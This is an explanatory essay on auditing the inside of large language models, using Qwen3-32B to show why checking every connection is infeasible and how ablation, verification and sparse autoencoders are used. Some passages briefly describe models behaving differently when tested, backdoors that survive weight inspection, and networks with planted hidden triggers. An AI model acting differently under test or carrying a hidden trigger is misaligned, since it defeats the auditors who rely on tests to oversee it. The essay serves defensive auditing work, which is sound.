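# Auditing the inside of a very large neural network: why every connection cannot be checked, and how to choose what to examine

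## What the parts of a neural network are and what it means to audit them

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. It contains a neural network, which is a long chain of multiplications and additions. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers in that chain by adjusting each one slightly, over and over, until the network predicts its training text well. Qwen3-32B, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2025, has about 32.8 billion of these numbers. Anyone can download them and look at any one of them, but will learn almost nothing by doing so.

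Anyone who wants to know how such a network works inside therefore has to choose where to look. The model's developers can offer little help. They design the training process, but in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*). Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out those mechanisms after training, and most methods for auditing the inside of a model come from it.

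A connection, also called a weight or parameter, is a number that training sets and that the network multiplies or adds when it runs. Connections stay the same whatever the user types. An activation is a number the network computes internally while processing a particular input, so activations change with the input.

### Following one word through the network

Most large language models, including Qwen3-32B, are transformers, which have many layers with the same structure, one after another. As an example, we can follow the last word of the unfinished sentence "The capital of France is" through these layers.

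The software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words; in this sentence each word is one token. The network then looks up each token's row of numbers in a large table called the embedding. The row for "is" has 5,120 numbers, which become the starting value of a running vector. Each of the 64 layers takes the running vector as input, computes something from it and adds the result back in, which is the only way the layers pass anything on.

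At the start, the vector at "is" holds nothing about France. Attention heads add that information by moving it from one position in the text to another, and every layer of Qwen3-32B has 64 of them. For each head, the layer multiplies running vectors by connections to produce lists of 128 numbers: a query for the current position, and a key and a value for that position and every earlier one. The head multiplies the query by each key, entry by entry, and sums the products, which gives one score per position. The softmax formula turns the scores into shares that add up to one, and the head mixes the values in those shares. *Reconstructing Item Characteristic Curves using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Ormerod, 2026) calls the result "a weighted mixture of the entire history". The head adds this mixture to the running vector at "is". If the query at "is" matches the key at "France" well,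 most of the mixture comes from "France".

The second half of the layer handles each position separately. It consists of 25,600 neurons. A neuron, as Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, define it, is a single unit in the middle of this feed-forward part, and its output is one activation. In Qwen3-32B the calculation is

activation = SiLU(a · x) × (b · x)

where x is the running vector after a rescaling step, a and b are two lists of 5,120 connections, and the dot means multiplying entry by entry and summing. SiLU(z) is z / (1 + e^(−z)), a curve that leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and squashes large negative ones to almost zero. The neuron then multiplies its activation by a third list of 5,120 connections and adds the result to the running vector. So each neuron has 15,360 connections of its own and, for each token, exactly one activation.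 One can imagine a neuron whose activation is high when the vector carries both "capital" and "France", and whose third list pushes the vector towards "Paris". Whether Qwen3-32B contains such a neuron is something that somebody would have to check.

After the last layer, another large table of connections turns the running vector into a score z for every token in the vocabulary. The network applies softmax again to turn these scores into probabilities, so token i has probability e^(z_i) divided by the sum of e^(z_j) over all tokens j. The software picks a token, most likely "Paris", appends it to the text and runs the whole network again for the next one.

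### Where the billions come from

The Qwen Team (2025), in *Qwen3 Technical Report*, gives the layout of Qwen3-32B as 64 layers with 64 query heads each. The heads do not all have their own keys and values. Groups of eight share one set, which saves memory, so a layer has only eight sets. (An auditor who interferes with one set of keys therefore disturbs eight heads at once.) The model is dense, meaning that all the connections in its layers take part in processing every token. With the vector width of 5,120 and the head width of 128, the count for one layer is a matter of multiplication:

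| Part of one layer | Calculation | Connections |
|---|---|---|
| Queries for 64 heads | 5,120 × 64 × 128 | 41,943,040 |
| Keys, 8 shared sets | 5,120 × 8 × 128 | 5,242,880 |
| Values, 8 shared sets | 5,120 × 8 × 128 | 5,242,880 |
| Output of the heads | 64 × 128 × 5,120 | 41,943,040 |
| Neurons | 25,600 × 3 × 5,120 | 393,216,000 |
| Rescaling factors | 2 × 5,120 + 2 × 128 | 10,496 |
| One layer | | 487,598,336 |

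About four fifths of a layer's connections belong to its neurons. The 64 layers, plus 5,120 rescaling factors at the end, have 31,206,298,624 connections in total, exactly the figure that *Task-Stratified Knowledge Scaling Laws for Post-Training Quantized Large Language Models* (2025) gives for Qwen3-32B. The embedding and the output table each add 151,936 × 5,120 connections, or about 1.56 billion together, which brings the total to 32,762,123,264. Qwen's model card rounds these figures to 31.2 billion without the two tables and 32.8 billion with them. At two bytes per connection, the model takes up 65.5 gigabytes of disk space, which a good desktop computer can easily store.

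The network has fewer attention heads and neurons than connections. Multiplying the number of layers by the number of heads in each layer gives 4,096 attention heads. Multiplying the number of layers by the width of the feed-forward part gives 1,638,400 neurons. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) counts neurons the same way in models of similar size. There is about one neuron for every 20,000 connections, but each neuron produces a new activation for every token, so a document of a thousand tokens yields about 1.6 billion activations.

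Qwen3-32B is a mid-sized model by late-2026 standards. Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the largest models with public weights, has 2.8 trillion connections, about 104 billion of which are active at a time, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

### Features, circuits and ablation

Designers specify a network's connections, neurons and heads. Researchers also study parts that they have to find, because training doesn't necessarily keep each concept in a single neuron. A feature is a pattern of activations that researchers take to stand for one concept, such as "this text is about France". The pattern may spread over many neurons, each of which may also belong to many other patterns. Researchers usually find features by training a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activations as a small number of active features. A circuit is a set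 of parts that together carry out one identifiable computation. In the example, the circuit for naming a capital might consist of a few heads that copy information about France to the end of the sentence and some neurons that use the country to produce the name of its capital.

The words "take to stand for" matter in that definition. A researcher who sees a neuron with high activations on sentences about France has found a correlation. The neuron may do nothing for the answer "Paris"; it may be involved in choosing between French and English spelling, or its effect may cancel out further on. To find out, one interferes with the network. Ablation means switching a part off, or fixing its output at some constant value, and then running the model to see what changes. If "Paris" drops from a probability of 0.9 to 0.1 when a neuron is off, the neuron contributes to that answer on that sentence.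 (A related technique, activation patching, swaps in the activation that the part had on another input.)

Tigges and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire used ablation in a later model of the same family, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Each time the model ran, they switched off the weakest 92.2% of its neuron activations. The model's loss, the standard measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%.

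The activations to remove were chosen afresh on every run, and a neuron that is weak on one input may be strong on the next, so the experiment does not show that 92.2% of the neurons are idle. The loss is also an average over a lot of text, so a behaviour that appears once in a million prompts could disappear without noticeably changing it. Auditors often care about such rare behaviours, so the choice of inputs and measurements can matter as much to them as the choice of what to switch off.

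### What an audit tests

An audit tests a stated claim about a model and reports the evidence. The auditor has to state the claim before testing it, and the claim has to be narrow enough that some result would count against it. For example, an auditor can test "Qwen3-32B refuses when a user asks in English for working malware" by collecting such requests, running the model on them and counting the refusals, but "Qwen3-32B is safe" is too broad to test. The auditor then reports the requests, the count, and what they did not try, such as requests in Korean.

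That claim is about the network's outputs. A claim about how the network produces them would be that Qwen3-32B refuses because some part of it detects the harm in the request, not because the request contains the word "malware". Counting refusals cannot settle this second claim, because both explanations predict a refusal on most of the obvious requests. Clever rewording of the requests can distinguish the two explanations up to a point, but beyond that the auditor needs to examine activations and ablate parts of the network.

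Auditors distinguish between two kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs and read outputs, as any customer can. With white-box access, the auditor also has the weights and can record and change activations. Anyone can get white-box access to Qwen3-32B because the Qwen Team published the weights under a permissive licence. The developer of a proprietary model decides who gets white-box access.

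Reasoning text is part of a model's output, so reading it is still black-box auditing. Qwen3 models have a "thinking mode" in which they write out intermediate steps before the answer. These steps are useful evidence, and a black-box auditor who can see them should read them. But the network produces them one token at a time by the same process as the answer, and nothing in the design guarantees that they describe the computation that led to the answer.

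Many claims about a model can be checked from its outputs alone. For example, a company can measure how often the model misfiles customer letters by having it sort a few thousand letters whose correct categories are known. The error rate will hold for future letters as long as they resemble the ones in the test.

Test results can mislead when the inputs a model meets in use differ from those in the test. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that recognise fish partly by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. Such a model does well on a test set full of photos of people holding their catch, but may fail on a fish in open water, and its score would not reveal this. A tester who already suspects the fingers can check by photographing a fish without them, so knowledge of the mechanism is most useful to a tester who does not yet know what to suspect.

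A harder case is a model that behaves differently under test. Test prompts often differ from ordinary ones. They may be tidier, for example, or come with an implausible story. If the network computes anything that tracks this difference, and its refusals depend on it, good behaviour in the test is weak evidence about behaviour in use. Running ten times as many similar prompts will not strengthen that evidence. An auditor with black-box access can try to make the prompts more realistic, but cannot directly tell when they are realistic enough. An auditor with white-box access can also search for activations that differ between test-like and ordinary prompts, ablate the parts that produce them, and see whether the refusals stop. A negative result would be less informative than a positive one, because the search may have missed the relevant part.

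Claims about a network's mechanisms need testing, and looking inside the network does not by itself amount to understanding it. For Sharkey and colleagues, understanding how a network reaches its decisions means being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve some other practical end, such as controlling it. By that standard, a plausible explanation of a neuron is worth little until somebody has used it to predict what the network does on inputs that were not used to develop the explanation.

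Reverse engineering a network can be divided into three steps: break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis. When a test fails, either the hypothesis was wrong or the network was divided in the wrong places, and it may be hard to tell which. An auditor can also start with a concept they care about and look for the parts that seem to correspond to it. Auditors with a specific worry will often prefer this approach because it avoids describing thousands of unrelated parts. However, it can only find concepts that somebody thought of in advance, and networks do not always use the ones people expect. For example, a small transformer learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. People would add the numbers and carry, but the network had learned a method built on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves. The researchers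 recognised the method only in retrospect.

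## Why checking every connection is out of reach

An auditor who examined every connection would not have to guess in advance which concepts a network uses. For Qwen3-32B, this approach faces four obstacles. There are too many connections, a single connection means almost nothing, behaviour depends on combinations of parts, and some of the questions an auditor would ask are provably hard. More computing power or AI labour can deal with the number of connections but helps much less with the other three obstacles, although AI labour might find ways around some of them.

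### The number of connections

One person looking at one connection per second without stopping would need about 1,040 years to get through the 32,762,123,264 connections in Qwen3-32B. But the work divides easily. Five thousand people working 1,800 hours a year each would finish in about a year, and AI systems could be faster.

Looking at a number doesn't tell anyone what it does, though. A better check would be to ablate each connection in turn and see whether the output changes. To run the network, a computer performs about two operations per connection for every token, a multiplication and an addition. On a single prompt of 100 tokens, the cost is therefore

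one run: 2 × 32.76 billion × 100 ≈ 6.55 × 10^12 operations

one run for each connection: 6.55 × 10^12 × 32.76 billion ≈ 2.15 × 10^23 operations

Training costs about six operations per connection per token, because working out how to adjust the connections takes about twice as much arithmetic as running the network. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* puts the training text at 36 trillion tokens: some 30 trillion of general text, about 5 trillion with more science, code and reasoning, and hundreds of billions from a collection of long texts. That gives

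training: 6 × 32.76 billion × 36 trillion ≈ 7.08 × 10^24 operations

By these totals, ablating every connection on 33 prompts would take as much compute as training the model. Thirty-three short prompts would test very little of what a model trained on text in 119 languages can do.

A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second would need 17 years to check every connection for one prompt. A rich auditor could pay for a thousand such chips and finish in about six days. The result would be a list of 32.8 billion effects for that prompt, most of them probably too small to distinguish from rounding error.

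### What one connection means

A neuron in the middle of Qwen3-32B has three lists of connections, a, b and c, and its activation is SiLU(a · x) × (b · x), where x is the rescaled running vector. The 3,000th entry of b might be 0.02. It multiplies the 3,000th number in x, which is a sum of contributions from the embedding and from heads and neurons in all earlier layers. Nobody can interpret the 0.02 without knowing what those parts contributed. The neuron then adds this product to 5,119 others, and the product's effect on the answer depends on c and on what later layers do with the result.

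Doubling every entry of b and halving every entry of c leaves the neuron's contribution the same for every x. Reversing all the signs in both lists also changes nothing. Reversing the signs for any selection of the 1,638,400 neurons therefore preserves the model's behavior, so at least 2^1,638,400 different sets of connections behave exactly like Qwen3-32B. An auditor can't learn anything from the sign or size of one entry of b without looking at the connections around it.

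The connections at the two ends of the network are easier to interpret because each row of the embedding and of the output table belongs to a known token. To interpret a connection in between, an auditor first has to work out what its inputs represent.

More computing power doesn't help here, because reading isolated numbers faster doesn't make them easier to understand. AI labour can help if it examines units larger than single connections. For example, it could describe each of the 1.6 million neurons, because an auditor can compare a neuron's activation with the text.

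### Combinations of parts

Ablating parts, or switching them off, one at a time can miss important ones. Suppose two attention heads both copy "France" to the end of "The capital of France is". With either head off, the other still copies it, and the model answers "Paris". An auditor who tests only single heads would conclude that neither matters. Switching off both would reveal the mistake, but the auditor has to know which two to try.

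Qwen3-32B has few enough attention heads that every small group of them can be tested. The table shows what testing every group of a given size would require on one 100-token prompt.

| Heads switched off together | Groups to test | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,096 | 2.7 × 10^16 |
| 2 | 8,386,560 | 5.5 × 10^19 |
| 3 | 11,444,858,880 | 7.5 × 10^22 |
| 4 | about 11.7 trillion | 7.7 × 10^25 |

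Testing the 11 billion triples would take about 1% of the compute used to train the model, but testing every group of four would take about eleven times the training compute. A circuit may contain many more than four heads, along with neurons, and the table covers only one prompt.

If the auditor doesn't know the size of the group, there are even more combinations to test. A set of n parts has 2^n subsets, so each added part doubles the number. With as much computation as training used, an auditor could test every subset of 40 heads on one prompt. A thousand times as much would be enough for 50 heads. All 4,096 heads have about 10^1233 subsets, too many to test with any amount of computing power. Even testing every pair of individual connections is infeasible, because there are about 5 × 10^20 pairs.

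Researchers search for circuits using shortcuts instead of trying every subset. For example, they remove one part at a time and leave it out if the network still shows the behaviour. Complexity theory addresses whether some shortcut could always find the right set.

### Questions that are provably hard

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves every case in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the case's size. For NP-complete problems, a computer can check a proposed answer quickly, but nobody knows a fast method that always finds one. A fast method for any one of these problems would give fast methods for all of them, and nearly all computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

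Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, applied this theory to explanations of a single decision. They studied multilayer perceptrons, which are networks made of layers of neurons without attention heads, with yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output. One of their examples is a system that rejects papers submitted to a journal. They analysed three questions that a disappointed researcher might ask:

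- Could a change to at most k features of the paper reverse the decision? This is NP-complete.
- Do some k features of the paper settle the decision, whatever the others are? This is probably harder still, because checking a proposed answer means considering every possible value of the remaining features.
- If some features are fixed, how many of the possible papers with those features would the system accept? This is #P-complete, which is the equivalent of NP-completeness for counting problems.

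Using a simpler network makes only some explanations easier to compute. For a perceptron with no hidden layers, there are fast methods for answering the questions about changing and settling the decision, but the counting question is just as hard as before.

These questions concern a network's inputs. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, asked about the neurons inside, again in multilayer perceptrons. Their questions closely match what an auditor does with ablation and activation patching:

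| Name | Exact question | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient circuit | Can at most u neurons, with the rest removed, give the same output on this input? | NP-complete |
| Circuit ablation | Can removing at most u neurons change the output on this input? | NP-complete |
| Circuit clamping | Can fixing at most u neurons at a given value change the output on this input? | NP-complete |
| Circuit patching | Can at most k neurons, given their activations from input y, produce y's output on every input in a list? | NP-complete |
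| Necessary circuit | Is there a set of at most k neurons that overlaps every sufficient circuit? | At least as hard as NP-complete |
| Circuit robustness | Does the output on this input survive the removal of any k neurons from a chosen group? | coNP-complete: a computer can quickly check a counterexample |

These results also hold for shallow networks. Adolfi and colleagues proved that, for every question in the table except robustness, no fast method can guarantee even an approximate answer, meaning a set close to the best possible size.

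A circuit that reproduces a model's behaviour on every possible input is harder to find than one that does so on a single input. This matters to auditors because a circuit can match the model on all the test prompts and fail on others. Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, found a similar gap when removing inputs from a classifier of handwritten digits that divides each image into 16 blocks. Eleven blocks were enough to reproduce all the classifier's decisions on 510 test images, but 15 were needed for all 4.3 billion possible images.

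Some useful questions can be answered quickly, such as which neurons have activations above a threshold on one list of inputs and below it on another. An auditor can also quickly find a sufficient circuit and one neuron it needs, by removing neurons one after another until the output changes, then putting the last one back. For Qwen3-32B and a 100-token prompt, this would take at most 1.6 million runs, or about 10^19 operations, a tiny fraction of the compute used to train it. However, the circuit may still contain many neurons that do nothing for the behaviour. Adolfi and colleagues think this explains why automated circuit-finding methods often return unneeded parts.

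All the hardness results describe the worst case. If the usual belief is right, no fast method works on every network, including networks built to encode a difficult logic puzzle. The results do not show that the same questions are hard for Qwen3-32B or any other particular trained network, and training may produce regularities that a clever method could use. Programs for solving logic puzzles often handle large practical cases of an NP-complete problem well, and Adolfi and colleagues suggest translating several of their questions into such puzzles. Checking whether even one input is unnecessary is also hard in general, but the digit classifier was a decision tree, and Simas used its branches to check this for all 4.3 billion images without visiting each one.

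Adolfi and colleagues say the evidence so far is against trained networks being easier to analyse than the worst case, because existing methods often disagree with each other or find circuits that do not reproduce the behaviour. That evidence seems fairly weak, since poor methods would also fail on an easy problem. More computing power will not change the worst case. AI researchers might discover structure in trained networks that makes the questions easier, but nobody knows whether there is enough of it.

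### Proving a property without understanding the parts

Formal verification is an attempt to prove mathematically that a network's output has some property for every input in a specified region, without having to explain the network's parts. For an image classifier, the property might be that the label stays the same however someone changes the pixels within a small limit.

Most leading tools push ranges of possible values through the network, layer by layer. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) uses a small example to show how these ranges become too wide. Suppose x₁ and x₂ both lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, which both lie between −2 and 2. The next layer adds y₁ and y₂. A tool that has kept only the two ranges calculates that the sum lies between −4 and 4,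 but the sum is 2x₁, which always lies between −2 and 2. Such errors build up with depth until the ranges are too wide to prove anything.

Better methods track how each value depends on the original inputs, but they use more memory. If the ranges are still too wide, a tool can split the problem into two cases, such as one where a neuron is on and one where it is off, and try again on each. Repeated splitting always gives an answer eventually for networks of ReLU neurons (which pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero), but the number of cases can double with each split. This kind of exact verification is also NP-complete.

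More hardware helps somewhat. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin divided both the network and the calculation between two graphics processors, each needed about half the memory. The ranges stayed accurate for a two-layer network, but their endpoints moved by more than 700 for a six-layer one. Dividing only the stored connections left the ranges unchanged and reduced peak memory by 34 to 39%.

The largest network in the 2025 neural network verification competition was an image classifier with 138 million connections, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). One benchmark, meant to encourage work on transformers, used two image transformers with only 68,000 to 76,000 connections, which the team that supplied them had deliberately made shallow and narrow. For these, the task was to prove that the label stayed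 the same when each pixel changed by at most 1/255 of its range. Some benchmarks required proofs over a network's whole range of inputs, but those networks were controllers with two to six inputs and a few thousand connections.

In 2026, tools were working at a similar scale. *Veriphi* (2026) describes a test on a model with 105.8 million connections that plans logistics for Airbus. For 4 of 10 sampled problems, the tool proved that the model tolerated changes of up to 5% in the problem's numbers. It took an average of 2.6 seconds per problem. Qwen3-32B is about 240 times as large as the competition's biggest image classifier and more than 400,000 times as large as the two shallow image transformers.

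Language models are hard to check partly because of their size and partly because the relevant inputs do not form a small region around one example. Qwen3-32B has a vocabulary of 151,669 tokens, so there are about 10^518 possible prompts of exactly 100 tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier with access only to inputs and outputs may have to try every possible prompt before it can prove a property. The way around this is to restrict the claim to prompts that fit an exact formal pattern, which a tool can analyze without listing the prompts. This could work for a claim about well-formed dates, for example, but nobody has an exact pattern that covers all requests for malware and nothing else.

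Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) proved in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that a dishonest developer who trains certain kinds of network can plant flaws that no examination can reliably detect, even with access to all the weights.

### Where reading the weights has worked

An auditor can find flaws in a very small network by reading its connections directly. Nusrat and Nusrat (2026) gave this job to a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*. Each network screened requests for radiotherapy plans, using eight numbers, mostly doses and volumes, to decide whether to send a request to automated planning or to a human specialist. Four written rules defined the correct decision. One required a specialist if the requested dose limit for the spinal cord was lower than the patient's anatomy allowed.

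The researchers planted flaws in 18 networks, each with 433 connections, by altering the training data:

- In 12 networks, one rule had applied during training only when another rule also applied, so the network could ignore it and still get every training case right.
- In 3 networks, the threshold for the spinal cord was wrong by 3 gray, the unit of radiation dose.
- In 3 networks, a hidden trigger sent certain faulty requests straight to automated planning if the volume to be treated was between 212 and 216 cubic centimetres.

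Claude received the rules and the connections but no data, and it could not run code. It named the broken rule in all 15 networks with an ignored rule or a wrong threshold, and found one of the three triggers. It also repaired each of these 16 networks, changing a median of three connections. Four larger networks, with 1,377 or 4,801 connections, were no harder for it, although all four had the same kind of flaw.

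Reading the networks revealed the wrong thresholds because every input has a name and a unit. Some neurons in the first layer compared the requested limit for the spinal cord with the lowest dose the anatomy allowed. Such a neuron switches on when the request falls short of that dose by −10b/w gray, where b is the neuron's constant term and w is its connection to the lowest possible dose. Calculating this threshold requires both b and w. In the faulty networks, the earliest of these neurons switched on at a shortfall of 2.5 to 2.7 gray, compared with 0.03 gray or less in the other networks. The inputs to the middle layers of Qwen3-32B have no such names or units.

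Claude was much worse at recognising networks that had nothing wrong with them. Of five healthy networks, it cleared two without being pushed for an answer, cleared a third only tentatively after running out of time, and never reached a verdict on a fourth. In the fifth, it reported a flaw that did not exist, and its attempted repair made 2,018 correct decisions wrong. An auditor has to be able to clear a good model, so this failure matters more than the high detection rate. Claude also sometimes found one flaw and missed another. Four practice networks had an accidental flaw as well as the planted one, and Claude missed the accidental flaw in all four.

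Ordinary testing was better at detecting flaws. Nusrat and Nusrat ran all 21 networks in the main experiment on about 400,000 requests and compared the decisions with the written rules. This took 0.4 seconds and separated every flawed network from every healthy one. Simple formulas applied to the connections also found all 15 ignored rules and wrong thresholds, although Nusrat and Nusrat chose the formulas knowing what kinds of flaw to expect. Claude added an explanation of how the flaw worked and a repair that left most of the network unchanged.

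Scaling this up would be difficult. At about ten characters per connection, a printout of Qwen3-32B would run to about 330 billion characters. The quicker of the two unforced clearances used about 115,000 tokens, or 266 per connection. At that rate, clearing Qwen3-32B would take nearly 9 trillion tokens, and the effort could easily grow faster than the number of connections, because connections also work in combination. Nusrat and Nusrat describe an experiment by Takehi and colleagues in which GPT-6 Astra failed on a much smaller model. It had the weights of two copies of a language model with 270 million connections, and could not tell which copy the researchers had trained to agree with its user.

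## Choosing which kind of part to examine

An auditor who doesn't examine single connections needs another way to divide the network into parts. Qwen3-32B already has two kinds of part, attention heads and neurons. Extracting two other kinds, features and weight components, requires further training. Features are recurring patterns in the activations that a sparse autoencoder picks out. Weight components are simpler tables of connections that add up to the network's original tables.

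| Kind of part | Number in Qwen3-32B | Cost of getting them | Readability | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connections | 32.8 billion | None | Almost none, except at the two ends of the network | Nothing, but each means little alone |
| Attention heads | 4,096 | None | Easy to see where a head takes information from, harder to see what it takes | The neurons, with four fifths of each layer's connections |
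| Neurons | 1,638,400 | None, plus about $75,000 for short descriptions | Disputed, but much better than researchers thought in 2023 | Attention heads, and patterns spread over many neurons |
| Features | As many as the trainer chooses | Training a second network for each layer | Often good | Rare concepts, and part of every activation |
| Weight components | Unknown until somebody extracts them | Another training run | Less well tested | Little of the network, if the split is accurate |

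One person could look at all the attention heads in about 680 hours, spending ten minutes on each. An auditor can see immediately from a head's attention shares where its information comes from. Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring the insides of language models, ranks heads by measures of this kind. A head with a high previous-token score mostly copies from the token just before. A head with a high induction score finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies from the token that followed it, which helps the model continue a repeated phrase.

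The auditor can't tell from these scores what the head copies. The value a head takes from "France" is a list of 128 numbers, which might encode the country, the grammar of the word or both. The same head may also do different things on different texts. Since heads have less than a fifth of each layer's connections, an audit of heads alone would skip most of the network.

### Superposition

The obvious way to interpret a neuron is to collect the passages that activate it most and look for what they have in common. Sometimes they share nothing obvious. For example, a famous neuron in an image model was active on both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, meaning it seems to have several unrelated functions.

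For several years the leading explanation was superposition, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated in very small networks. A network uses superposition if it represents more features than it has numbers to store them in. Suppose a layer has two neurons and needs to represent three concepts. It can give each concept its own pair of activations:

France: (1, 0)

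cooking: (−0.5, 0.87)

football: (−0.5, −0.87)

Drawn as arrows, the three pairs point 120 degrees apart. To check for France, a later part of the network multiplies the layer's activations by France's pair, entry by entry, and sums the products. The result is 1 for a text about France and −0.5 for one about cooking or football, and a neuron that turns negative numbers into zero can remove the −0.5. For a French recipe, the result is only 0.5, because cooking adds −0.5 to France's 1. The scheme works well only if the concepts rarely appear in the same text.

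The first neuron changes with all three concepts, and the second is positive for cooking and negative for football. Neither stands for any one concept, so an auditor who read them one at a time would find two confusing mixtures.

A network with more neurons has room for many more concepts. Qwen3-32B's running vector is a list of 5,120 numbers, and two random directions in a space of that size typically overlap by about 0.014, where 1 means that they are identical. A network of this width can therefore represent far more than 5,120 concepts with little interference between any two of them.

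The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* argues that a neuron with several meanings does not prove that a network uses superposition. For example, two neurons could represent two concepts as (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both neurons would then be active for both concepts, even though there are as many neurons as concepts. With or without superposition, the auditor has to convert the activations into another form before reading them, which is the purpose of a sparse autoencoder.

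### Sparse autoencoders and the concepts they miss

A sparse autoencoder takes a list of activations x, such as the running vector after one layer, and tries to rebuild it from a small number of features. Feature i has two lists of connections, e_i for detecting it and d_i for writing it back:

strength of feature i: f_i = ReLU(e_i · x + a constant)

rebuilt activations: f_1 × d_1 + f_2 × d_2 + … + another constant list

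As before, ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Training reduces the squared difference between the real and rebuilt activations, plus a penalty that grows with each feature's strength and pushes most strengths to zero. In the example with two neurons, a successful autoencoder would have three features, and only the France feature would be active on a text about Paris.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic trained three autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a large commercial model. The autoencoders had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. Many features were easy to name. One was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it, although the autoencoder's training data contained only text. When the researchers fixed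 this feature at ten times its highest natural strength, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge.

Templeton and colleagues also compared random samples of features and neurons, and found the features clearly easier to interpret. For 82% of the features they checked, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. In 2024, these results made a good case for examining features instead of neurons.

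The autoencoders missed a great deal, though. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in the largest autoencoder. Increasing the autoencoder's size to 34 million features helped less than that number suggests, because about 65% of them were dead, meaning they were never active on a sample of 10 million tokens. That left about 12 million in use.

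Rare concepts were the most likely to be missing. Chemical elements that came up often in the training text almost always had a feature, while rarely mentioned ones did not. As a rule of thumb, an autoencoder with N live features had an even chance of including a concept that made up about one in N tokens. A concept that comes up once in a billion tokens would need about a billion live features. This is awkward for auditors, because a secret trigger phrase or a rare kind of request may well be that uncommon. (A missing feature does not mean that the information is missing. Features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.)

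Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably short by orders of magnitude, and that finding all the features in all the layers would take much more compute than training the model had taken. The same arithmetic for Qwen3-32B gives a similar answer. Each feature needs two lists of 5,120 connections. An autoencoder with 34 million features for one layer would have about 344 billion connections, ten times as many as the model it was meant to explain. One with a billion features would have 10.24 trillion. If it had to meet each concept 100 times in order to learn it, which is only a guess, it would need 100 billion tokens of text:

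one layer: 6 × 10.24 trillion × 100 billion ≈ 6.1 × 10^24 operations

That is almost as much as the 7.08 × 10^24 operations used to train Qwen3-32B, and the model has 64 layers. Templeton and colleagues suggested autoencoders that run only partly on each token, which would reduce the computation.

It also isn't clear that a model has a definite number of features. The smallest autoencoder had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven. If an auditor reports having examined 90% of a model's features, that means 90% of the features one particular autoencoder found.

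The features also don't account for everything in the activations. The Anthropic autoencoders explained at least 65% of the variation, and the remainder can matter a lot to the model's performance. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated the effect of replacing the real activations at a single layer with the rebuilt ones. With the best autoencoders of the time, the model usually became as bad at predicting text as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Whatever an auditor is looking for could be in the part that the autoencoder failed to rebuild.

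Readable features can also be misleading. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares the problem to a brain-imaging study of a dead salmon, in which the then-standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to predict social emotions. Sparse autoencoders and several other methods can produce plausible explanations of untrained networks, whose connections are still random. A cautious auditor would run the same procedure on a randomised copy of Qwen3-32B and give weight only to findings that do not also appear in the copy.

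Autoencoders are still worth using when someone else has already trained them. Neuronpedia lists a set for Qwen3 models by the researcher Adam Karvonen and a collection called Qwen Scope by Alibaba, which develops Qwen. Before relying on an autoencoder, an auditor should check which model, layer and text it was trained on. The text Anthropic used to train its autoencoders in 2024 contained none of the formatted conversations that Claude sees when it talks to users, and an audit of a chatbot is mostly about such conversations.

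### Splitting up the connections

Weight decomposition describes a network's tables of connections, whereas an autoencoder describes the activations those tables produce. The method splits each table into a sum of simple tables, each of which responds to one direction in its input and produces output along one direction. Training adjusts these pieces until they add up to the original table and, on any one input, most of them can be switched off without changing the model's answer. The pieces that stay on for texts about France would then be the parts of the network that process information about France.

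Weight decomposition is attractive because its pieces add up to the network itself, so there need not be a large unexplained remainder. Neurons are one way of splitting the tables of weights in the feed-forward part, with one piece per row or column. Weight decomposition tests whether another split would be simpler.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, points out that a decomposition method called VPD found fewer live pieces than neurons in the feed-forward part of a language model. This is evidence against superposition, because one would expect more pieces than neurons if each neuron took part in many unrelated computations. The evidence is not conclusive, since a method that missed rare computations, as autoencoders miss rare concepts, would also give a low count.

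Linsefors does expect something like superposition in the running vector, where it is needed much more. In Qwen3-32B, 1.6 million neurons and 4,096 heads all write to the same 5,120 numbers. Each of a layer's 25,600 neurons has its own activation, so the neurons are much less crowded. Superposition everywhere in the network would also create too much interference between concepts. If Linsefors is right, an auditor may need an autoencoder to read the running vector but could read the neurons directly.

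### The return to neurons

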